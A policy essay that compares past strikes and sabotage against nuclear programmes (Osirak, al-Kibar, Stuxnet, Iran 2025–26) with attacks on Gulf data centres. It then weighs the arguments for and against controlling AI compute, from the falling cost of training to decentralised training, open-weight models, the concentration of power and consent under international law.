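### Two destroyed reactors

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because it feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid gained years if Iraq was close to a bomb, but the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose 2005 study is the basis of Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), concluded that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. It might not have produced enough for one bomb until well into the 1990s. Iraq would probably have had trouble hiding the attempt, because French technicians worked at the site and IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

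After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and that by 1987 Iraq was working on the weapon itself. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, the fullest account, uses Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. It finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years after the attack.

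The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises this finding as showing that the raid was counterproductive. Braut-Hegghammer's own verdict of "mixed effects" seems fairer. If Reiter is right about the reactor, Iraq may have come close to a bomb sooner than it would have with Osirak intact. But that assumes Saddam would not have started a weapons programme without the raid, during a long war with Iran, and nobody can be sure of that.

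Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has argued that neither the Iraqi nor the Syrian nuclear programme ever fully resumed. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this for Iraq, where UN inspectors were surprised after the 1991 Gulf War by how far the work had advanced. Iraq's programme ended because a coalition defeated the country and inspectors then dismantled the equipment, which no air strike could have done alone.

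Syria is a much stronger example for advocates of force. Israeli jets destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria denied that it was one, bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel made restraint easier by not officially acknowledging the strike for more than ten years, which spared President Assad a public humiliation. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, writes that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them, but no replacement reactor had been found by the time Assad fell in December 2024.

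Syria had one reactor and had relied on North Korean help to build it, so it could not easily start again after the strike. The strike explains why Syria had no reactor in the first few years afterwards. From 2011 Syria was also fighting a civil war, and the strike's effect cannot be separated from the war's.

### A worm in the centrifuges

Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, which can then fuel a reactor or, at much higher purity, a bomb. A computer worm called Stuxnet reached the centrifuge controllers at Iran's Natanz plant. It sped the centrifuges up and slowed them down until some broke, and hid the changes from the operators. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel wrote it.

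IAEA inspectors counted about 8,700 centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009. Over the next few months Iran took about 1,000 of them, or 11%, out of service. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought the Stuxnet worm was the likely cause. The plant still produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that an internal American estimate put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were doubtful. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the worm had done little to slow Iran's progress towards a possible bomb. The higher estimate makes sense only if it counts centrifuges that Iran would otherwise have added. The number of centrifuges at Natanz rose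 by more than half in the nine months before the damage, then hardly rose for two years. Stuxnet may have caused that pause, but sanctions and shortages of materials could also have caused it.

The worm spread beyond its target to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, but it did little harm to most of them because its attack code ran only on controllers arranged like those at Natanz. After security researchers found it in 2010, Iran could defend against it. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, and American officials blamed it for attacks in 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and disrupted American banks' websites.

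A negotiated agreement in 2015 achieved much more. Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage, roughly thirteen times as many as it lost to Stuxnet. It also gave up most of its enriched uranium and admitted inspectors. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja would hope, but sanctions are at least as good an explanation. The agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018.

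### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with weapons including the largest US conventional bombs. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges at Fordow but said that nobody could yet assess the underground halls (UN News, 2025).

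President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked first assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon publicly estimated it at up to two years. These figures partly measured different things, because a country can be years from repairing an enrichment plant but only months from a bomb if it has kept its uranium and can set up a few centrifuges elsewhere.

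Iran kept most of its uranium. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which needs little more work to reach the 90% used in weapons. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could get through the tunnels. With further enrichment, the uranium would be enough for nine or ten bombs.

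The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors could measure the stockpile. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that Iran was still letting inspectors into undamaged sites but not into the bombed ones.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the June 2025 strikes, and bombed nuclear sites again. On 27 October Grossi said the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Sixteen months without repairs is longer than the most pessimistic early estimate of the setback, so the damage was not trivial. But the second campaign makes it impossible to say how long the effects of the first would have lasted on their own. Iran may also prefer to build somewhere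 safer than to repair sites that have been bombed twice. In September Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described alarm about one candidate, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

The fighting also spread to countries that had not attacked Iran. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to switch on its backup diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

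### The wider record

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts just over a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Several came during wars. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for Germany's atomic research, but the Germans had it running again within months. The Allies then had to bomb the plant and sink a ferry carrying the remaining stock. In the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Iranian power reactor at Bushehr. Iran did not complete it until 2011, with Russian help.

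In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann compare attacks on nuclear programmes and find that some delayed the target's programme while others made little difference. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes that a precise strike may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive the work underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. It expects the worst results when the target already has advanced nuclear skills. The cases are too few and too different for an average delay to mean much.

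Some advocates think the main benefit of strikes is deterrence. After the June 2025 strikes, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders around the world would think twice about starting a weapons programme. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects the idea that bombing is a promising new form of arms control. Kroenig may be right about some leaders, but a decision not to start a programme leaves no evidence. Iraq's response to the Osirak strike shows that an attack can also make a leader want a bomb more.

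### Data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 no country had bombed a large commercial cloud data centre. On 1 March, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS confirmed all three incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

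Two of the three zones in AWS's Emirates region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours. Delivery apps and business software were also affected, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

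AWS's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones in the Emirates, and its whole Bahrain region was still offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But most customers had started up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Iran's cruise missile strike on the Bahrain site in July apparently did not affect Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

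*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) counts at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by August. Some claims are doubtful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*, Dubai denied Iran's claim to have hit a data centre linked to Oracle there, but Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a partner of AWS.

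A missile destroyed Bank Sepah's digital security centre in Tehran on 11 March while the bank was processing soldiers' pay. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that online banking at Sepah and another large bank was unavailable. That disruption was already in its second day, so the missile cannot have caused all of it.

There is little sign that Iran wanted to stop anyone from developing AI. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, and an Iranian news agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to find out what such centres did for the enemy. AI was still part of the context, because news organisations had reported that American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two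 researchers at the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings were used for military work. It suggests that Iran mainly wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies and to disrupt daily life.

Iran's threat to Stargate, the huge AI campus that OpenAI and others are building in Abu Dhabi, had a similar purpose. Iran said it would carry out the threat if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. It was using the campus as leverage, and could have used an oil refinery in much the same way.

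### What carries over to AI

When Iraq lost the Osirak reactor, it also lost the work done there, because it had only one such reactor and could not get another. The events in the Gulf showed that losing a building does not always mean losing the work done in it. An AI company has chips in many places and can move at least some of its work when it loses a site.

A rough calculation shows how much time a strike might take from a developer. If its compute was growing fourfold a year, like the largest training runs, and an attack destroyed a share f of it, then:

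delay in years = log(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ log 4

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to get back to the earlier level |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 4 weeks |
| 25% | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 75% | 1 year |
| 90% | 20 months |

A site with 400,000 H100-equivalents would have held 24% of the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, or a little over two months' growth. The formula assumes that new chips keep arriving at the old rate and that there is space to install them, so a sustained campaign would do more damage than one raid. A strike could also disrupt AI training more than past strikes disrupted Amazon's customers, because a bank can move to a cloud company's spare servers, but almost no one has 100,000 connected AI chips sitting idle.

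In the AI industry, the closest equivalent to Osirak is a chip factory rather than a data centre. A strike on TSMC's plants in Taiwan would stop most production of advanced AI chips, and rebuilding would take years. But it would cut off supplies to nearly every AI developer in the world, probably including those in the attacker's own country.

Finished models are even harder to destroy than Iran's uranium. The bombs wrecked centrifuges but left the uranium, and moving uranium still takes people and tunnels. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries. A company that stored its only copy at one site would lose it, as some Amazon customers lost data, but anyone expecting sabotage would make backups. To stop a model from being completed, an attack would have to come before training finished, and even then the engineers would keep what they had learned.

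A government whose AI project is attacked is likely to respond by hiding it, as Iraq did. The Emirates are already considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If the project survived, the government could disperse its chips among smaller sites, which would slow the work but make it much harder to find. Foreign officials might then know less about the project than they did before the attack, as the IAEA now knows less about Iran's uranium.

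A short delay may still matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Six months made little difference to Iraq's decade-long programme, but it is close to the seven months by which Chinese AI models have trailed American ones. The nuclear cases are weak evidence for this, because none involved two rivals racing so closely.

Civilian harm would depend on the target. The Gulf sites were general-purpose clouds used by banks and shops, while a cluster built only for training might have no outside users. But a company like OpenAI also uses its chips to serve customers, and an attacker could not easily tell from outside which buildings did so. Losing a delivery app for a day is an annoyance, but a hospital that relied on a model to read scans could not wait that long.

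Retaliation is the biggest difference. In 1981 Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to Israel, and Syria did not retaliate in 2007. Iran responded to the bombing of 2026 with months of attacks across the Gulf, although it is much weaker than the United States. China or the United States could do far more damage. Iran's military said that the missile at Bank Sepah had given it a "free hand" against economic targets, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), and within hours it had named banks linked to the United States and Israel as targets. It said its July attack on Amazon was a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant.

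Fear of retaliation or international condemnation might not be enough to rule out an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found little support for the idea that either fear holds attackers back. States accepted serious consequences when they thought the other side might use its weapons or behave aggressively. This supports the case for MAIM, because its threats work only if rivals believe them.

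But most of the states attacked were weak. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear programme, though American officials considered it before China's first test in 1964 and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had only a few bombs.

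## The case against controlling compute at all

Past sabotage and air strikes mostly just caused delays. Some critics think every control on chips also only causes a delay, which gets shorter each year, and gives dangerous powers to whoever runs it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an extreme version of this view, held by a scholar named Mueller. He argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best.

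### Falling compute needs

Training a program to label photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell because chips became cheaper and better algorithms needed fewer operations.

Cheaper chips help everyone who is allowed to buy them, but better algorithms are the bigger problem for a limit written in operations. Take an ability that needs a training run of 10²⁶ operations today, and suppose that the requirement falls threefold a year. It reaches 10²⁴, a hundredth of today's figure, after:

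log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for two smaller amounts of compute. One is what 16 H100s can do in a year at half speed (2.5 × 10²³ operations), included because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. The other is what one very good gaming card can do in a year (about 3 × 10²¹ operations), ignoring that a single card has too little memory to train a large model.

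| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a fall of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The 60-fold rate in the last row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has yet used to match a given score. That measure is the relevant one for a regulator worried about imitators, but the 60-fold figure depends on weights that the paper's author chose by judgement.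 All these estimates are shaky because developers seldom disclose their training compute, and tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years.

A better-known figure measures the price of running a finished model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. The fall reflects competition and cheaper hardware as well as better software, and it slows as a level of performance ages, from 75-fold a year at first to under fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributed only about threefold of it to algorithms.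 The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't belong in the table, but the falling price does make it harder to limit how many people can afford to run a capable model.

Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less from new algorithms than the table assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found the transformer about six times as efficient as an older network design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, much of the measured progress is available only to people who already have a lot of compute. But the paper extrapolates its results to 10²³ operations, a hundred thousand times more than its largest experiment used. Epoch AI thinks that better training data also explains much of the progress, and a small developer can copy data or generate it with somebody else's model.

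### Training without a large data centre

Controls on chips also assume that a serious training run needs one big, visible site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could stop being true. In distributed training, a developer splits a run among several clusters. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small companies pool their machines over the internet, so no regulator can stop the run by switching off one building.

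Slow internet connections are the obstacle to training a large model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a network exchanging full updates after every step, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. In one workaround, each site completes as many as 500 steps before exchanging anything, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold for a small loss of quality. That loss grows with the number of sites, and a run spread over 10,000 of them might need six times as much compute as a run in one place.

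At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the leading models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would struggle to find enough chips. The largest effort of this kind was Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4.

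That is reassuring about the most advanced models, but not about a low limit on training compute. Templar, the largest decentralised network at the time, performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. At that rate it would pass 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, in 13 days. Matching that rate would take about 1,800 H100s running at half speed, and their owners could keep them in 113 clusters of 16, each too small for the draft treaty to monitor. The draft would ban further research on decentralised training methods, but researchers have already published many of them.

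### Models anyone can download

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one, because some developers publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for hacking and other computer-security tasks. Even open models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind on several tests in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

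Chip controls can prevent or delay the training of an AI model, but they can do very little once its weights are public.

Supporters of strict control concede most of this. Barnett (2026) works at MIRI, which wants large training runs banned. In *The Closing Window*, he lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He expects controls on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train such a model. He concludes that governments should act soon, whereas sceptics see the same facts as a reason not to bother. They disagree about whether a few years' delay is worth having, which depends on what people would do with the time.

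### The head start of the largest developers

Pilz and colleagues give the best reply to the argument from decay. They describe a model's performance as:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ is the number of operations the money buys, and fₐ is the performance those operations produce. When chips or algorithms improve, reaching a given performance costs less, so more people can do it (the access effect). At the same time, a given budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spender moves further ahead (the performance effect).

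Suppose that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year, and that three developers can use 10²⁷, 10²⁵ and 10²³ operations. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations today, the largest developer can reach it now, the second in two years and the third in four. By then the largest developer, without adding chips, can do what would take 10³¹ operations with today's methods.

So the few developers with the most compute will usually discover a new danger first, and a government that watches them gets a warning. Pilz and colleagues want the government to use the time before a second developer arrives to prepare. That interval is two years in the example, but it would be more than four years with a threefold fall and about 13 months with a 60-fold fall.

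The reply seems right about who will get a dangerous ability first, but too hopeful about how long others will take, because it considers only people who train their own models. If somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, everyone else gets it that day, and recent experience suggests that such weights are published within three to seven months. Rules on releasing dangerous models would therefore lengthen the warning more than lower compute thresholds would.

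Decay counts most against fixed, low limits, such as the draft treaty's, and against any hope that a single strike or act of sabotage could permanently prevent a particular ability from being developed. It counts much less against measures aimed at whoever has the most compute. Regulators can raise reporting thresholds as the largest runs grow. Export controls and cloud checks still affect how many chips a rival has for training and for serving users, and Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls remain relevant even if training spreads out. Off-switches in the largest clusters would also remain useful as long as the danger came from the newest models.

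### Power over the registers and switches

The second objection would apply even if controls worked perfectly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made it in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responding to proposals to license the developers of large models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, because its developer, like the maker of a computer, cannot foresee every use. A regulator who insists on safety would therefore have to let only a few people hold the model itself and leave everyone else with a limited service. Those few would have great power over the rest, and their positions would attract the people who most wanted power. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models.

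This objection grows stronger the more dangerous AI is. People who think AI could overpower armies have the most reason both to want controls and to fear whoever operates them. Those who think it is an ordinary product need not worry much about who controls it.

Later writers have described specific ways that concentrating control of AI could cause harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few suppliers creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it. In a 2025 report on AI-assisted coups, the research group Forethought points out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, but that a small group with exclusive control of very capable AI might not need them.

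The fear of favouritism has some support in existing policy, such as the exemption for American companies in the rule of November 2026 and Washington's share of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Both decisions show how easily a security power becomes a tool of trade policy, though neither shows that officials were corrupt.

Critics who fear surveillance are responding more to proposals than to current law. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, inspectors trying to contain that capability would have to watch clusters a hundredth of the size after a little over four years. Barnett suggests that governments could limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards cloud services. If training spread to small sites, internet providers might have to look for suspicious traffic. He also discusses regular interviews with AI researchers. A rule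 that at first covers a few dozen companies could therefore extend to university departments, and it could still fail at its purpose because smugglers would not comply.

One answer from supporters of control is to keep the scope narrow. A threshold of thousands of chips exempts nearly everyone, and a government can raise it as chips improve. This works well for rules aimed at the largest developers. It is much less convincing for rules meant to keep a fixed level of AI capability from everyone, because those rules have to cover more people every year.

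Another answer is to share the keys, as Buterin and Petrie propose. No government has adopted either design, and Buterin's cannot switch off computing power in one country alone, which is what most governments would want a switch to do.

The last answer is that power over AI is concentrated even without controls. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and leaving them unregulated would not spread it more widely. Kryś and colleagues hope that decentralised AI could reduce harmful concentrations of power, but networks with a thousandth of the leaders' compute are a long way from doing so. This answer is a good argument for making those companies report what they are doing, but a poor one for letting one government shut down their compute, because that would create a second concentration of power.

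The objection therefore counts most against measures that let a few officials choose their targets: export licences granted case by case, off-switches controlled by one government, a treaty council of two members, and sabotage or strikes by a state that decides alone whether they are justified. It has little force against public reporting, which makes powerful companies explain themselves to people with less power. Chip registers and cloud identity checks fall in between, and their danger depends on how small a customer they cover and who may read the records.

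### Spending on defences instead

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the fullest account of what to do instead of controlling compute. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they think the best place to stop misuse is usually where an attacker tries to do harm. A model asked to write a polite email has no information about whether the email will be used for fraud. Spam filters and web browsers have more information about the attack, and they work whichever model wrote the message.

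Defence in computer security means using AI to find and repair faults before criminals find them. In biology, it means making weapons harder to build. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who already knew how to build a weapon. Unlike a ban on large training runs, many such defences would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear, since they also help against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers.

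Where money is concerned, the strength of this argument depends heavily on the measure. Location checks are so cheap that scrapping them would fund very little biosafety work. Export controls cost far more. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that they reduced the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. That money would not otherwise have gone to vaccine research, but supporters of the controls should still have to justify the loss against other uses of effort. Officials' time may be scarcer than money, particularly in a small agency that has to police chip smuggling around the world.

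Some harms may happen too quickly for any defence to stop them. Pilz and colleagues argue that successful defence depends on how far ahead the defender's model is and on whether attack is easier than defence in that field. A developer with a better model can find and repair faults in its own software before a weaker model finds them. Barry's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind suggests that the developer would have about half a year to do this. That is long enough to write a repair, but often too short for every hospital and water company to install it.

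Biology looks worse, because a very good model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval exceptionally fast, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That is still longer than any lag between closed and open-weight models measured in late 2026. A danger could therefore become available to everyone before its remedy existed, even if developers reported the danger on the day they found it.

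Pilz and colleagues add that if the most advanced models are themselves hard to control, nobody can safely rely on them for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that hard-to-control models will lead to catastrophe, partly because they expect businesses to keep people in charge of important decisions. A government that chose resilience over chip controls could still end up monitoring its citizens, because protecting them from AI-written manipulation might mean reading their private messages.

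These objections make it hard to treat resilience as a complete substitute for controls, but they don't justify every control. A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to repair software, screen DNA orders or develop vaccines, and a government that put all its effort into the delay would waste it. The case for defences is strongest against costly measures that promise only time, such as broad export bans, long halts to training and military strikes. It doesn't rule out cheap location checks, and defences depend on reporting, because the people preparing them have to know what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements and incident reporting.

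## Where consent, reciprocity and reversibility fail

Opponents of compute controls mostly fear the people who would run them. That fear is weakest when those subject to a control have agreed to it, the authority that imposes it also obeys it, and everyone can recover if it proves to be a mistake. The table applies these three tests to each measure. "Retorsion", in the last column, is the legal term for an unfriendly but lawful act.

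| Measure | Consent | Reciprocity | Reversibility | Place in international law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies answer to their own legislature | Yes, among large developers | Yes, unless secrets leak | Domestic law |
| Registration | As for reporting, but a global register needs each state's agreement | Yes, if every owner registers | Yes, unless the register leaks | Domestic law or treaty |
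| Cloud identity checks | Customers accept standard terms | No, where only foreigners face them | Yes for access, no for privacy | Domestic law |
| Location checks | New buyers accept them as a condition of sale | No, while they cover only chips abroad | Yes | Usually a condition of sale |
| Export controls | Neither foreign buyers nor their governments agree | No | Licence yes; lost time and lead no | Retorsion, unless they break trade rules |
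| Off-switch held by one state | Only from buyers who knew about it | No | Chips yes; lost time, lead and trust no | Disputed |
| Off-switch shared by several bodies | From states that join | Yes | Chips yes, lead mostly; lost time no | Treaty |
| Treaty limits | From members only | Same limits, unequal votes | Partly, since a state that leaves gives up its chips | Treaty |
| Sabotage | None | Mutual threat, no agreed rule | Depends on backups and on what the attacker changed | Disputed, unless serious enough to count as force |
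| Kinetic strikes | None | Mutual threat, no agreed rule | No | Force, unlawful outside narrow exceptions |

### Whose consent

An off-switch in a Malaysian data centre affects at least five parties. Nvidia makes the chips, a cloud company in Johor buys them, Malaysia governs the site, China may have companies renting computing power there, and a hospital may keep its records on the machines.

Nvidia's consent is the easiest to get and matters least. As an American company, it can lobby Congress or sue the government, and it can pass much of the burden to its customers. When Nvidia decided in November to require location software abroad, its customers there had to run it.

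A buyer who reads the terms before paying has agreed to them in a way that the owner of an older chip has not, but that agreement covers only what the buyer accepted. Similarly, under Article 20 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state's consent excuses another state's act only if the act stays within the limits of that consent. For example, a country that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not thereby consented to flights carrying troops. By analogy, a cloud company's agreement to report where its chips are does not permit anyone to use the same software to shut them down.

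Malaysia can block inspectors more easily than it can block signal checks. An American official needs Malaysia's permission to investigate in Johor, but a server in Singapore can time the replies of a chip there without that permission. This is partly why signal checks appeal to Washington. It also gives host states a good reason to ask for a say in how the checks work and who sees the results.

The hospital's patients don't consent to a shutdown of the data centre that holds its records. They have usually never heard of the data centre, and no practical scheme could ask them all. Notice is the best available substitute for consent, because it gives the hospital time to move the records. The remote access rule allows existing data centres 90 days, and an expiring weekly licence allows a few days at most. A remote stop command might allow no time at all, so its speed, though useful in an emergency,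 is its worst feature on this test.

### Agreement under pressure

A Malaysian company may accept location software only because it would otherwise lose access to Nvidia's chips. Whether its agreement counts as consent depends on what it could fairly expect without the deal. If Nvidia had always been free to refuse the sale, the software is part of an offer that leaves the company better off. The same offer looks like a threat if the company could buy chips freely last year and the US government took that freedom away to gain bargaining power.

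When buyers have another supplier, supporters of the condition can fairly argue that nobody has a right to American chips and that sellers often attach conditions to sales. But the main alternative outside the American supply chain is Huawei, which makes far too few AI chips to meet demand. A buyer's signature therefore suggests that it prefers chips with the software to no chips, but is poor evidence that it thinks the condition is fair. The pressure is clearest when, to get repairs for a chip it already owns, a buyer must accept an update that adds a switch.

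Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by threatening unlawful force is void, but one obtained through economic pressure is not. Developing countries asked the drafting conference to include economic pressure, but got only a declaration condemning it. If Malaysia signed an inspection agreement to keep its supply of chips, the agreement would therefore almost certainly be valid.

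This rule creates a problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to help states obtain transparency from their rivals. If China agreed to admit inspectors because the United States had threatened to bomb its data centres, China could later argue that the agreement was never valid. A treaty obtained by threatening to withhold chips would be legally sounder.

The Vienna Convention also provides that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. If India stays out of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, it is therefore not bound by the promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression. Even if India would benefit from a halt, international law does not presume a state's consent on the ground that it would have agreed if asked.

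Even among members, consent to a future attack is unusual. The closest precedent is probably the African Union's founding act, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The assembly of member states decides whether to intervene, whereas the AI draft would let a single member decide to attack another over that state's objections.

The Security Council can bind states that refuse to sign a treaty. States agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the United Nations, and the Council can impose economic measures or authorise force against a threat to peace. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A resolution on AI training would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, so none of those five could be bound by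 a rule it opposed. Other states' consent would be weak. India, for example, would have given its consent decades earlier, to a body in which it has no permanent seat.

### The same duty for both sides

California's reporting law treats OpenAI and Google alike, so each reveals about as much as the other. But reporting rules are less even-handed between companies and governments. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government can demand reports on commercial work while keeping its own similar work secret.

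An export ban is one-sided by design, and the United States has objected to comparable treatment. When China announced export controls on rare earths in October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Both governments describe their own restrictions as security measures and call the other's coercive.

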